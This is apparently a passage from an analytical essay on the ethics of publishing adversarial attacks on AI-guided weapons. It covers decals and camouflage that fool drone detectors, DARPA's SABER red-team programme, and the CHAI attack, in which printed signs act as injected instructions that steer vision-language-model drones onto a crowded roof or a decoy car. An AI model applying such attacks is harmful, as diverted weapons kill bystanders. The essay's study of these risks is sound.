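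In simulation, one decal's success rate against an open model fell from 69.1 per cent at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 3.6 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. It also fell as the camera's view became more slanted, reaching zero beyond 60 degrees from the vertical. A drone flying at Scaleout's 20 metres a second covers 30 metres in 1.5 seconds, so a decal that works only within that range would usually take effect after the drone had chosen its target.

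Those figures are for a model that labels every pixel of an image. Scaleout's software uses the other common kind, a detector that draws a box around each object. The decals did almost nothing against the four detectors tested. The researchers compared each adversarial decal with one of the same size that was not designed to fool a model, and the adversarial decal beat this control by at most 2.6 percentage points. Between half and nine-tenths of its apparent success came from having any object on the roof at all, so success rates measured without such a control are hard to trust.

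The researchers then printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs. They detected no effect, but the test was so small that its result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 13.3 per cent, a range that includes the 12.1 per cent predicted by the simulation. Earlier physical tests had mixed results. Shrestha and colleagues cite one team that reported success with patches on and near real cars, and two that found the attack much weaker or harder in practice than on a screen.

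A pattern copied from a paper is also at a disadvantage because it has to work for every vehicle and at every height. When the researchers fitted a separate pattern to each of 24 images, the attack succeeded in all 24, but one printable pattern for all vehicles succeeded in 10. Fitting a pattern to each image is not a practical attack, because nobody knows in advance exactly which image a drone will take.

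These results suggest that 0.1 is a reasonable guess for an untested pattern against an unknown weapon, though it may be too high. The results come from cars, simulations and toys, so they cannot rule out that a particular pattern fools a particular weapon every time.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers some evidence, although nobody has quantified it. In June 2026 photographs appeared of Russian military trucks in black-and-white patterns, some striped like zebras and others covered in swirls. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Ukraine had stepped up its attacks on supply vehicles as far as 200 kilometres behind the front, using the US-made Hornet among other drones. The Hornet's operator reportedly picks a target, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then flies into it.

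*Rusija pronašla neobičan način obrane od ukrajinskih dronova koji koriste umjetnu inteligenciju*, an article from the Croatian outlet Dnevnik.hr that draws on the defence site The War Zone, adds that the paint covered almost every visible surface, including the wheels. The planners probably hope the paint will lower the software's confidence below the level needed for an attack. How well this works is still unclear.

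Two experts who spoke to RFE/RL thought dazzle paint could work for a while. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy said that patterns missing from a drone's training images would certainly affect its detector. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the paint makes a truck look unlike anything the model has learned to recognise. But he expected any one design to work only briefly, because the drone's developers can retrain the model on thousands of images of painted trucks. The Russians can then change the paint, and the cycle starts again. The swirls, which appeared after the stripes, may be a sign of this. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, said that Russia was continuously testing new camouflage and Ukraine was continuously adapting, but declined to give specifics.

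The spokesperson also said that a human always authorises the strikes. A person can see at once that a zebra-striped truck is a truck, so the paint helps against such a drone only if the software never draws the operator's attention to the truck. The paint would probably work better against an autonomous weapon, which has no operator. But once a model has learned to recognise the stripes, they could make the truck easier to find than plain green paint would.

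Neither report credits the idea to a research paper. The British navy painted its ships in dazzling patterns from 1917 to confuse submarine crews, and Russia had already tried cruder tricks on machines, laying tyres on the wings of parked aircraft in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer-vision models struggled to recognise a plane with tyres on it. Russia has also painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete.

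This fits the example's assumption that an army will usually find such tricks on its own. It also suggests that 0.2 is too low for the group when the trick takes only a tin of paint. A paper adds more when it describes an attack that nobody would find by trial and error, such as a pattern calculated to fool one family of models.

### How long a pattern lasts

Retraining may take less work than Humphreys suggests. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 1,000 training images to make detectors for aerial images harder to fool. They blacked out the background in some of the images and put patches of random pixels on the cars. This trains a detector to recognise a car that is partly covered, so the defender does not need to have seen the attacker's pattern. The detectors still recognised ordinary cars with confidence above 0.90, and under attack their confidence was up to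 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defences. The team also tested the defence against attackers who knew about it, and confirmed the improvement with printed patches.

The main experiments used a fixed camera above a street and patches on car roofs. A moving drone and a truck painted all over are harder cases. Still, a weapon maker with a few hundred labelled images could probably reduce the effect of many patterns before anyone used them.

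A repair can endanger bystanders. De Cubber pointed out that a weapon's definition of a target has to stay narrow, because developers who train it on military buses do not want it to recognise school buses as targets. A model that accepts trucks in any colour or pattern has fewer ways to tell a military truck from a civilian one, and the Hornets were looking for targets on roads that civilians also use. Retraining on the specific new paint design avoids some of this danger, but has to be repeated for each new design.

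In the worked example, the paper helps much less if the maker soon retrains the weapon. Suppose the group meets the weapon 100 times a month for a year. If the sheet keeps working one time in ten, it protects a vehicle in 120 of the 1,200 encounters, and 0.8 × 120 = 96 of those are due to the paper. If the maker retrains the weapon after two months and the sheet's success rate falls to 0.02, the sheet protects 20 vehicles in the first two months and 20 in the remaining ten, and only 0.8 × 40 = 32 of those are due to the paper. The maker may have learned about the sheet from the same paper.

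### What armies already know

US Marines used simple tricks to evade a robot's detection system in a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The story comes from *Four Battlegrounds*, a book by the former Pentagon analyst Paul Scharre, and several journalists have retold it, including Hauptman (2023) in *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box*. DARPA's engineers spent six days improving the system with the Marines' help. According to Business Insider, the Marines then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to reach it unnoticed. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one walked up wrapped in the branches of a fir tree. All eight succeeded, as DARPA's deputy director Phil Root says in a passage quoted in PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023).

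This is one anecdote about a system still in development. The Marines needed no research on adversarial attacks, but they had spent nearly a week with the machine, and most people threatened by an autonomous weapon will never have that chance.

Armies also pay for more systematic work, and much of it is public. Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024), in *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, name military camouflage as a possible use of their methods. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, released its code and data, and found that practical disguises were weaker. On realistic computer-generated images, an unrestricted pattern hid 70.0 per cent of vehicles from the detectors, after allowing for chance changes. A version made of coarse blocks in a few fixed colours, with the windows left clear, hid 44.6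 per cent. Random blocks of colour over the whole vehicle hid 20.2 per cent. The team did not paint any real vehicles.

The same two institutions went further with funding from the Army laboratory. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, used an image generator to blend vehicles into their surroundings, for example by making parked cars look like nearby trees. The camouflage also worked well against open detectors that they had not designed it to fool. On aerial photographs from New Zealand, one such detector's accuracy score fell from 95.4 to 19.3 out of 100. For the physical test, however, they projected the camouflage onto 3D-printed models and photographed them with a smartphone. Projection avoids the problems of real paint, including shine, weather and views from several sides.

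Researchers at Fraunhofer IOSB, a German applied-research institute, presented *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) at a military communications conference. They designed clothing patterns that look like ordinary splinter camouflage but make people harder for a detector to find. In the best case, the detector's score on computer-generated people fell from 0.70 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. The patterns also worked to varying degrees on four generations of the YOLO family of detectors. Scaleout's small model is related to a later branch of that family. But the effect largely disappeared when the researchers recoloured the same shapes with a different palette, and changing a single colour could weaken it noticeably. Mud, fading or a poor printer might weaken it too. The code is public, but the researchers left physical tests for later and do not claim that the clothing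 would hide a real person.

Anyone can read these papers, so an army's involvement does not mean that only armies benefit. Armies, unlike ambulance services, can test the methods on real military machines, but even they have done little of this. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the official page of a programme to change that, researchers usually test such attacks under much tidier conditions than a battlefield offers, and nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings. Striped trucks might now count as a demonstration, if anyone publishes the results.

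SABER aims to build a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, has said that there is no well-developed way to test the AI systems the US military already has in the field, DARPA reports. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian describes a programme of about two years, with nine months of exercises against self-driving ground vehicles and then a similar round against drones. He also thinks earlier work has focused too much on the AI model, when an enemy could just as well attack the sensors, the data links or the surroundings.

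The red team will face a ground vehicle with colour cameras and a laser scanner, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. Asked in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) whether defeating a single sensor would be enough, DARPA answers that the team will need to consider effects on multiple sensors. Paint that fools a colour camera may do nothing to a thermal one, although researchers have made clothing that hides people from thermal detectors.

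DARPA also plans to vary how much inside information the team gets about each system, to see how much difference it makes. The results would replace some of the invented numbers in the worked example. If they stay secret, the US military will know which published attacks work on its machines, but an ambulance service reading the same papers will still have to guess.

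## What is the case for publishing?

There are four main arguments for publishing attacks on autonomous weapons. Publication may protect people hunted by drones, give lawmakers and buyers evidence of how easily such weapons fail, help makers of civilian products fix the same flaws, and let other researchers test whether an attack works. The arguments depend on different readers, some of whom need the attack pattern itself and others only the finding.

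### Protection for people under attack

Short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians in Ukraine and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Deadly Drones* (2025). Russian attacks on Ukrainian-controlled territory caused 89 per cent of the casualties, and 62 per cent of those were in Kherson region, where the Dnipro river separates the two armies. Drones struck ambulances and emergency crews at least 29 times. In October 2026, short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380, according to the mission's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026).

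Many of these attacks look deliberate. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) documents at least 45 strikes in and around Kherson that appeared to target civilians or civilian property. In one, a drone followed a 23-year-old cyclist for nearly 300 metres and then dropped a munition that injured her. In *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity targeting civilian population through drone attacks* (2025), the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian drone attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the river amounted to the crimes against humanity of murder and forcible transfer. The commission also examined Russian allegations against Ukrainian drone units but could not reach a conclusion, partly because it had no access to the occupied territory.

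Nobody had a right to attack these people, so helping them hide would wrong no one. They have few other defences. Some residents told the UN mission that they hoped clouds, fog or darkness would shield them when they drove. A bus driver in Kherson could not calculate a pattern that fools a neural network, but could print a published one.

But people steered most of these drones by live video, so a sheet that hides a van from software would not have hidden it from the pilot. The ambulances also carried emblems that the pilots should have recognised. The casualty figures are strong evidence that civilians need protection, but much weaker evidence that an attack on AI would provide it.

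Some drones no longer have a pilot, though. On 6 July 2026 a drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation of the strike. Drones of this type had a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer but no antenna, and none of the six or so flying in the group was transmitting. Ukrainian experts believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and the drone then chose its final target there, such as a propane tank. The account relies on Ukrainian officials and investigators, who showed the reporters the wreckage of two similar drones.

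By October an adviser to Ukraine's president was reporting dozens of such drones a day around Zaporizhzhia, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. Piloted drones probably still kill far more civilians, but the number of drones that a pattern could fool is growing. A pattern might not have saved the three people at the petrol station, because a drone that cannot find a propane tank may choose the pumps or a parked car instead.

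The law of war protects ambulances on the understanding that attackers can recognise them, and Human Rights Watch urges Ukraine to give emergency crews protective equipment that nobody could mistake for military gear. Camouflage paint would make an ambulance harder to recognise, whereas an adversarial pattern could in principle hide it from software while leaving its emblem obvious to a person. But if the weapon's maker has trained it to spare ambulances, the pattern could stop it from recognising one.

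### A warning system that anyone can copy

*DroneShield-AI* (Bayizere, 2026) describes software that detects drones by their radio signals, motor noise and appearance on an ordinary camera, then warns an operator. The equipment, mostly a laptop, costs about $500 to $780. Marius Bayizere, an independent researcher in Kigali, released all the code and trained models, reasoning that wide access to protective technology does more humanitarian good than the "marginal dual-use risk of a detection-only framework" does harm.

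Two deaths in eastern Congo motivated Bayizere's work on a detector. In February 2026 a Congolese army drone killed Willy Ngoma, the military spokesperson of the M23 rebel group and a commander under UN sanctions. In March a strike of disputed origin killed Karine Buisset, who worked for the UN children's agency UNICEF, in a residential building in Goma. A warning might have saved either of them. Buisset was a civilian, but the army could probably target Ngoma lawfully because he was an officer in an armed group at war. Bayizere treats both deaths as evidence of the same need and suggests that armed forces, peacekeepers and aid organisations could all use the system, so even a detector protects fighters as well as civilians.

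Detection is still safer to publish than an attack, because an alarm does not change the drone's course and so cannot divert it to the house next door. Detection is also harder for the drone's maker to defeat, since a software update cannot silence the motors. But it can be dangerous when it reveals a person, as the DroneID receiver did when the signal it detected revealed the pilot. Bayizere's system also does more than warn, because it recommends jamming at its third alert level.

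How much an alarm protects people depends on how early it comes. In Bayizere's example, the system detects a drone 900 metres away that is approaching at 30 metres a second, which leaves 30 seconds. A drone like those in Zaporizhzhia sends no radio signal, so the system would have to hear or see it. Bayizere cites another team whose microphones detected drones at up to 80 metres. At the same speed, that leaves less than three seconds, whereas a pattern on the roof of a van needs no warning time.

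Civilians might therefore want both. But Bayizere's defence of open release rests on the low risk of a system that only detects, so it doesn't automatically extend to attacks. Anyone who publishes an attack has to show separately that the benefit outweighs the danger to people near the intended target.

### Evidence for lawmakers and buyers

Published attacks already serve as evidence in the debate about regulating autonomous weapons. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, use them to argue for meaningful human control, the idea that people must keep real influence over a weapon's use of force. Researchers had made AI systems mistake a school bus for an ostrich and a turtle for a rifle. Others used a cheap projector to make a system read a stop sign as a 30-mph speed limit. A person would not make these mistakes, which could be catastrophic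 in a war.

Amoroso and colleagues argue that even if autonomous weapons eventually make fewer errors than competent, conscientious soldiers, as some people expect, they could still make a disastrous error in a situation their designers had not foreseen. A person with a substantive part in the decision might prevent it, so they describe human control as a "fail-safe". They also apply the argument to a proposal by the International Committee of the Red Cross to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon might satisfy that rule in normal use but not once an enemy attacks its AI.

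This reasoning depends on open research, which supplied all of its examples. But a fail-safe that leaves the decision to a human does not protect civilians from an operator who intends to kill them. In Kherson, the operators had live video, could see cars, buses and people in gardens, and attacked them anyway.

Amoroso and colleagues could answer that a fail-safe is meant to catch a machine's mistakes, and that human control also leaves somebody to hold responsible. The UN commission identified individual perpetrators, drone units and commanders behind the attacks along the Dnipro. At Zaporizhzhia, somebody programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and so bears some responsibility, but it is harder to say who chose the final target. The argument for human control still holds against the objection, but only as protection against error.

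Another premise has weakened since 2022. Amoroso and colleagues state that attacks that manipulate a model's input cannot be patched, because the weakness is inherent in today's deep learning. The ARMOR experiments suggest that retraining can at least reduce the effect of many patterns. Published attacks help makers improve their models, and each improvement weakens any argument for human control that relies on the models' fragility. Amoroso and colleagues also argue for human control on grounds that do not depend on fragility, including the dignity of the people a machine would kill.

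Buyers need more specific evidence than lawmakers do. In the test of four popular cars, both successful attacks worked on the same car, so a customer would learn little about a particular model from knowing that AI is fragile in general. A purchasing officer can use a more specific warning, such as Xie's advice that police should reconsider drones like the ones FlyTrap captured.

Treaty negotiators and purchasing officers need to know what was attacked, under what conditions and how often the attack succeeded, but they don't need a file that prints a working pattern. Their needs are a strong argument for publishing findings, including failures, but give little reason to publish such files.

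### Repairs to civilian products

Bayizere's drone detector uses YOLOv8 Nano, the same small open model that Scaleout used to find targets. A flaw in the model might prevent a weapon from recognizing a truck, or keep the detector from warning a clinic about a weapon. Bayizere could retrain the detector, but only after learning of the flaw. No one has a list of everyone who has built a product on a free model, so private warnings cannot reach them all.

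A drawback of repairs is that they also reach armed users. Human Rights Watch found that Russian forces had used quadcopters made by the Chinese companies DJI and Autel to attack civilians in Kherson. Both companies replied that combat use was against their policies and described what they do to prevent it. DJI may thus have made both a drone used to film a cyclist on holiday and one used to hunt a cyclist in Kherson. An update that makes DJI's tracking software harder to fool would presumably improve both.

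For now, civilians probably gain more from such repairs than attackers do. The Kherson operators chose and followed people by watching a screen, so better tracking software adds little to what they can already do. A driver whose car misreads a stop sign, however, may have no time to correct the mistake. Attackers will gain more as armed drones do more of their own searching and tracking, and how much they gain could depend on the component. Repairing a general model for finding vehicles from the air may help a weapon considerably, but repairing a car's road-sign reader helps no drone.

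A maker can repair a product without the public knowing about the flaw, if it wants to and is able to. Where no good repair exists, as the FlyTrap researchers found for the trackers they attacked, users who know about the flaw can still change what they do. A police force, for example, can keep its drones away from people with patterned umbrellas, or stop using automatic tracking in risky situations.

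### Results that other people can test

*DroneShield-AI* is also a useful example of a flawed published result. Its abstract reports 96.1 per cent accuracy for the combined system. After building and testing the system, Bayizere added a note that no combined accuracy could be reported, because the radio, sound and camera components were trained on three separate data sets and no data set recorded the same events with all three types of sensor.

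The sound component's 98.12 per cent accuracy also meant less than it seemed, because a simple method using four statistics reached 93.25 per cent on the same recordings. The recordings with and without drones came from different sources, so software could score well by recognising the source. Bayizere also found a bug in how the components were combined. Given background noise, all three correctly detected no drone, but the software combined their outputs into a threat score of 0.68 out of 1, which is in the range that the design labels "critical", with an emergency response. Bayizere fixed the bug and reported it, but the 96.1 per cent figure remains in the abstract.

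Bayizere found these problems without outside help, so they are better evidence for testing than for publishing. But the code and trained models are public, which lets a sceptic check the corrections too. Without publication, an aid organisation would have to take the author's word for them.

An untested attack can lead people to take risks that an untested detector usually would not. Residents in some parts of the front line told the UN mission that they avoided all travel by car. Someone who believes that a printed sheet hides their van may start driving again. The road-sign attack that looked best on paper would still seem effective if a second team had not published its failure on real cars.

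Secrecy would not stop armies from learning about such attacks. Amoroso and colleagues describe a military race to identify and exploit the weaknesses of AI systems, in which each side's defences prompt the other to develop stronger attacks. Armies can also examine real weapons. According to Meduza, the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine its code and see what kinds of target it was trained to attack. The owner of a petrol station has no such access, and might find a list of those targets more useful than any adversarial pattern, since covering the right tank with a tarpaulin might be enough to protect it.

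Publishing may narrow the gap between what armies and ambulance services know about these attacks, because armies usually learn less from a paper than ambulance services do, but aggressors can read it too.

### Attacks as resistance

The most explicit argument that attacks on AI can do good concerns surveillance. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) uses facial recognition as its example. Security researchers usually call anyone who interferes with a system an attacker, but that person could be a protester who does not want the police to identify her. A face-recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence against one also works against the other. Albert and colleagues also describe photographers altering pictures of protests so that software does not detect the faces, and people using attacks to learn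 whether a company trained its model on their photographs.

The argument applies to weapons at least as strongly in one respect, because people under an armed drone, like people watched by a surveillance system, often have no say in its use and no way to opt out, and they may lose their lives. It is weaker in another respect, because soldiers can wear the pattern as easily as civilians can.

Albert and colleagues raise a serious objection themselves in a scenario they call "not-so-hypothetical". Protesters cover their faces, and the state adopts software that recognises covered faces. The protesters wear clothing that confuses the software, and the state counters with a toolkit published by the Chinese company Baidu. When the protesters turn to specially printed glasses, the state stops using faces and identifies people by their eyes or their walk. Both sides use published research, and the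 protesters end up under more intrusive surveillance. A weapon maker could respond similarly to roof patterns by adding a thermal camera or by accepting a wider range of objects as targets, which could put more civilians at risk.

As a remedy, they want companies that sell AI systems to refuse to help clients harden those systems against people whose human rights are at stake. They admit that voluntary measures have struggled to stop governments from abusing commercial spyware. An arms maker has even less reason to agree, since its customers pay for weapons that work.

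The case for attacks as resistance also depends on the people who need them, or somebody acting for them, reading the research and turning it into something usable before the other side adapts. Researchers have mostly not written with those readers in mind. *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) examined 91 papers on attacks and defences from the 2020 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 88 included a statement on the wider effects of the work, which the conference required that year. 62 of the statements treated making AI systems harder to attack as good in itself, whatever the system was for. 38 cast attackers as bad and defenders as good, and only 8 rejected that view. The military had helped to fund 32 of the 91 papers. The statements were short and written to satisfy a new rule, so they are a rough guide to what researchers believe,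 and opinions may have changed since, but few of the writers seem to have considered that a reader might have good reason to attack.

A conference paper is unlikely to reach a bus driver in Kherson directly. An emergency service or aid organisation would have to find the paper, test the pattern, print it and tell people when it won't work. Publishing the pattern in a ready-to-use form would help, like the free program Ukrainian soldiers used to hide from DJI's tracking signal.

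## What is the case against publishing?

If a bus driver can print and use a pattern that fools an autonomous weapon, the crew of a rocket launcher can do so just as easily. The weapon may strike someone else instead, or return a few months later with better software. Once the pattern is public, nobody can withdraw it.

### A fooled weapon may strike someone else

The clearest demonstration is an attack on vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and respond in text. Some developers use these models to make decisions for drones and cars. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) showed that such a model may treat writing in the scene as an instruction. The attack is a printed sign, which someone can put up without access to the machine.

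In one simulated test, a drone in trouble had to choose between landing on an empty roof and a crowded one. With no sign, OpenAI's GPT-4o never chose the crowded roof. With a sign on the crowded roof, it chose that roof in 72.8 per cent of trials, and in 71.4 per cent when tested on images that had not been used to design the sign. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives 68.1 per cent for this test, presumably from an earlier version of the paper. InternVL, an open model, chose the crowded roof in 66.4 per cent of trials with the sign and 15.5 per cent without it.

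These trials used still images. In continuous simulated flights, a sign sent the drone to the wrong roof 92 per cent of the time. That roof held debris, so the figure does not measure how often a drone would land on people.

Another of the team's tests was closer to what a weapon might do. It used CloudTrack, software that lets a drone search for something a person has described in words. A detector finds all the cars, and a vision-language model checks which one fits the description. When the team put a sign on an ordinary car, the software accepted it as the police car it was looking for in 92.0 per cent of trials. If a weapon searched for military vehicles this way, somebody could mark a neighbour's car as the target. An attacker who used a removable display could take it away afterwards, leaving investigators little evidence.

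The sign would not affect a weapon like Scaleout's, whose detector cannot read. Burbano and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks work only on systems with a language model. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, though newer models are still vulnerable. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has conceded that attacks of this kind can probably never be ruled out completely.

If a weapon misled by a sign kills civilians, the side that launched the weapon and the side that put up the sign can each blame the other. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, warns that while each side denies being the attacker, both may fail to take the precautions that the law requires of an attacker.

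Most deception in war is lawful, including ruses such as decoys, camouflage and false signals. Kwik thinks patterns that fool an AI fit the category of ruses very well. By default, then, a strike by a fooled AI remains the act of the side that launched the weapon, just as a bomb that misses because of a trick is still an attack by the side that dropped it.

Under Rule 45 of the Oslo Manual, a 2020 guide to the law of armed conflict, anyone who seizes control of a weapon becomes responsible for its use, to a degree that depends on how much control they have and for how long. The lawyer William Boothby contrasts this with a "parry", which turns a weapon away without choosing a new target and does not shift responsibility. The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* makes a similar point about deflection.

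A misleading pattern usually falls between a hijacking and a parry. Kwik would judge such cases by what the people using the pattern intended or could foresee.

| What the deception is meant to do | Do its users take on an attacker's duties? |
|---|---|
| Make the weapon strike its own side | Yes |
| Make the weapon strike civilians | Yes, and they break the law by attacking civilians |
| Make the weapon waste its fire on anything else | Yes, if they can foresee harm |
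| Make the weapon unreliable in general | Depends on how clearly they can foresee harm |
| Hide people or equipment from the weapon | Usually not |

An attacker has to check that a target is legitimate, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain, and take precautions. People who only use a countermeasure must still take care to spare civilians, but they do not have to weigh civilian harm against military gain. Kwik illustrates the third row with a Second World War case in which British false intelligence led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods. The British presumably wanted to protect their military sites and did not want to lose homes.

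The Oslo Manual is more lenient towards deceivers who foresee that a weapon will strike indiscriminately but don't intend it. In that case, an attacker's duties appear to stay with the side that launched the weapon. Kwik would give those duties to the deceivers too, because the launching side often cannot spot the pattern beforehand. That side would still have to keep its weapons reliable and watch for faults.

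The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024) tells a fictional story that shows how published research could lead to civilians being shot. An occupying army's automatic guns shoot dozens of villagers coming home from market, all carrying toy turtles. The army's enemy had handed out the toys, whose shells carried a pattern that AI recognises as a rifle. University researchers have made a real turtle like this and published their method. Kwik, who wrote the story, considers handing out the toys itself an attack on civilians.

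None of this rules out publishing a pattern that only hides a vehicle, which is the kind of deception the law restricts least. But a drone that loses one target may keep searching and kill someone else. A researcher can test for this by putting a second vehicle in the scene.

Suppose an ambulance carries four people and the car behind it carries one. If the drone strikes the car instead of the ambulance, three more people survive, which may be enough for someone who judges by outcomes. For someone who judges by rights, it also matters why the drone chose the car. The student's first print hides the ambulance, much as turning into a garage would, and few people would blame the driver if the drone then found another vehicle. The second print makes the drone follow the car behind, so a driver who uses it is using that car as a shield. Publishing the first print is therefore much easier to defend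 than publishing the second.

### The same paper helps both sides

Researchers who publish a method for hiding vehicles from AI targeting cannot control who uses it. In Ukraine, it would work for the Russian invaders' supply trucks as well as for Ukrainian ambulances.

Just war theory, the main philosophical tradition on the ethics of war, deals with when a side may go to war and how it may fight. In the traditional version these are separate questions, so soldiers on both sides may fight as long as they follow the rules, even if one side should never have started the war. An invader's soldier may therefore camouflage a truck just as a defender's may, and a researcher who improves the camouflage has not helped anyone break the rules. The researcher should worry mainly that the method could divert weapons onto civilians or help people get close enough to kill them.

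Revisionist just war theorists reject this separation. They hold that soldiers who kill for an unjust cause do wrong even when they follow the rules. On this view, hiding a truck that carries shells to an unjust invasion contributes to wrongful killing, and publishing the method may too. To judge a paper by this standard, its author would need to forecast which side will rely more on autonomous weapons and which will make better use of the paper. The author might attempt this for the war in Ukraine, but the paper will still be available in the next war, and nobody knows who will fight in it.

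The forecast matters less to people who think all autonomous weapons are wrong, for instance because a machine should never decide to kill a person. For them, disabling a weapon is good whoever owns it. But this reasoning supports only attacks that disable the weapon. A diverted weapon still selects somebody to kill, and a weapon that is taken over only changes owner. Even if using a weapon is wrong, that doesn't justify every way of stopping it. A truck that escapes may carry rockets that its crew will fire at a town, so someone can consistently believe that the defender should not use autonomous weapons and that nobody should help the truck get past them.

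Armies can often find such tricks without a paper, so the objection matters most for smaller groups. Kwik points out that a capable team with a 3D printer and no AI weapons of its own could turn a far richer opponent's weapons against it. Publication therefore tends to help the weaker side, even when that side is the attacker.

### Weapon makers read the papers too

Armed forces openly learn from published research. DARPA introduces its SABER programme by citing demonstrations since 2014 that an attacker can manipulate an AI through its input, along with later work on printed patches, poisoned data and stolen models. *Pentagon, rivals to play cat and mouse game with AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicts that the US military and its rivals will protect their own AI while developing attacks on each other's. The US Air Force's research office helped to fund CHAI,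 but it funds much basic research, so this does not prove that it had a weapon in mind.

A repair can also be easier for a weapon than for a civilian machine. Burbano and colleagues explain that the simple defenses against their signs work badly in public places. A self-driving car that ignored all writing could not follow a road worker's sign, and a robot can limit itself to instructions from verified people only if it knows in advance who they are. These problems matter little to a weapon that hunts missile launchers, because it doesn't need instructions from strangers. Its maker could probably have it ignore writing and lose little, although it would then also ignore the word "ambulance" on a van. A self-driving taxi that reads road signs would stay vulnerable.

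Publishing attacks could also weaken the protection that emblems give. The law forbids perfidy, which means winning an enemy's trust by pretending to have protected status and then betraying that trust. Kwik leans toward the view that only a human can be deceived in this sense, so a pattern that makes a weapon classify soldiers as Red Cross staff might not count as perfidy. If soldiers began to use such patterns, weapon makers would have a reason to give emblems less weight, which would put real Red Cross staff at greater risk.

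Whether publication leaves people worse off depends partly on what they would have had without it. In the earlier invented example, a group meets a weapon 1,200 times a year and has a 0.2 chance of discovering the printed sheet on its own. If the maker never learns of the sheet, the sheet protects on average 0.2 × 120 = 24 vehicles a year. If a paper reveals the sheet to everyone and the maker retrains the weapon after two months, the sheet protects 20 vehicles before the repair and 20 afterwards, so the group is still better off with the paper. But if the repair makes the sheet useless, it protects only 20 vehicles, and the group would have been better off without the paper.

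The people with the most to lose are therefore those who already have a trick that works. Ukrainian pilots were in that position when DJI blocked commands that had hidden them. People without a trick lose nothing from a repair that returns the weapon to its earlier state, unless the repair also improves the weapon in other ways.

A weapon that is harder to fool may even be safer for bystanders if its operators intend to strike only lawful targets, because it would kill fewer civilians by mistake. Kwik's villagers would have lived if the guns had recognised a toy. But the same improvement makes things worse when the operators intend to strike civilians, as they did in Kherson.

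Weapon makers may also learn less from published attacks than critics fear. RAND, a US research organisation, cites a 2018 review that found many published attack scenarios unrealistic or contrived. Training a weapon to resist an attack that nobody would attempt does little to improve it. This weakens the objection to publishing, but also the claim that the papers would protect anyone.

### Armies may surprise one another

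In 2010, automated trading systems reacted to one another so quickly that share prices collapsed within minutes. Financial markets now have rules to stop this from doing serious damage. In an essay for IEEE Spectrum (2020), the philosopher David Danks asks whether military AI could produce similar feedback loops and argues that adversarial attacks make them harder to foresee. People struggle to predict which inputs will fool an AI and what it will do once fooled. Armies are especially exposed because they want to send machines into enemy-controlled territory, where the enemy has the time and means to prepare deceptions.

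Like Amoroso and colleagues, Danks wants a person to take part in the decision or supervise it, though a supervisor might not have time to stop an autonomous weapon. But Danks worries most about systems that don't fire weapons. Armed forces collect more surveillance data than people can look at, so they use AI to filter it, and a commander may make a careful decision based on a false picture of the situation. The extreme case is AI that helps people interpret possible signs of a nuclear attack. Asking the AI to show its evidence helps only partly, because software on the sensor may already have discarded the original image, and people may not have time to examine it anyway.

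Attacks on swarms may also have unpredictable results. Kwik describes an attack in which an intruder joins a swarm of drones and sends false messages to the others. If the swarm has no central control, neither the owner nor the intruder may be able to predict what it will do, because its behaviour emerges from many small interactions.

These are stronger arguments against military uses of AI than against publishing. Danks's own examples came from published papers, and an army that had never heard of such failures would trust its systems more. In a 2018 white paper, the digital-rights group EFF similarly advised militaries to avoid some uses of machine learning until they better understood such attacks and could defend against them.

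Publishing a working attack may still add to the danger by letting more people cause an incident. If only a few armies could fool a border sentry gun, the governments on both sides would have some idea whom to suspect. If anyone with a printer could do it, a third party might provoke a clash that neither government wanted. A warning that such guns are easy to fool would inform both armies without showing anyone how to do it.

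### The least cautious team decides for everyone

A team that deletes its published code cannot recall the copies others have made. The printed pattern may stop working once makers retrain their models, but the method for calculating a new one remains useful.

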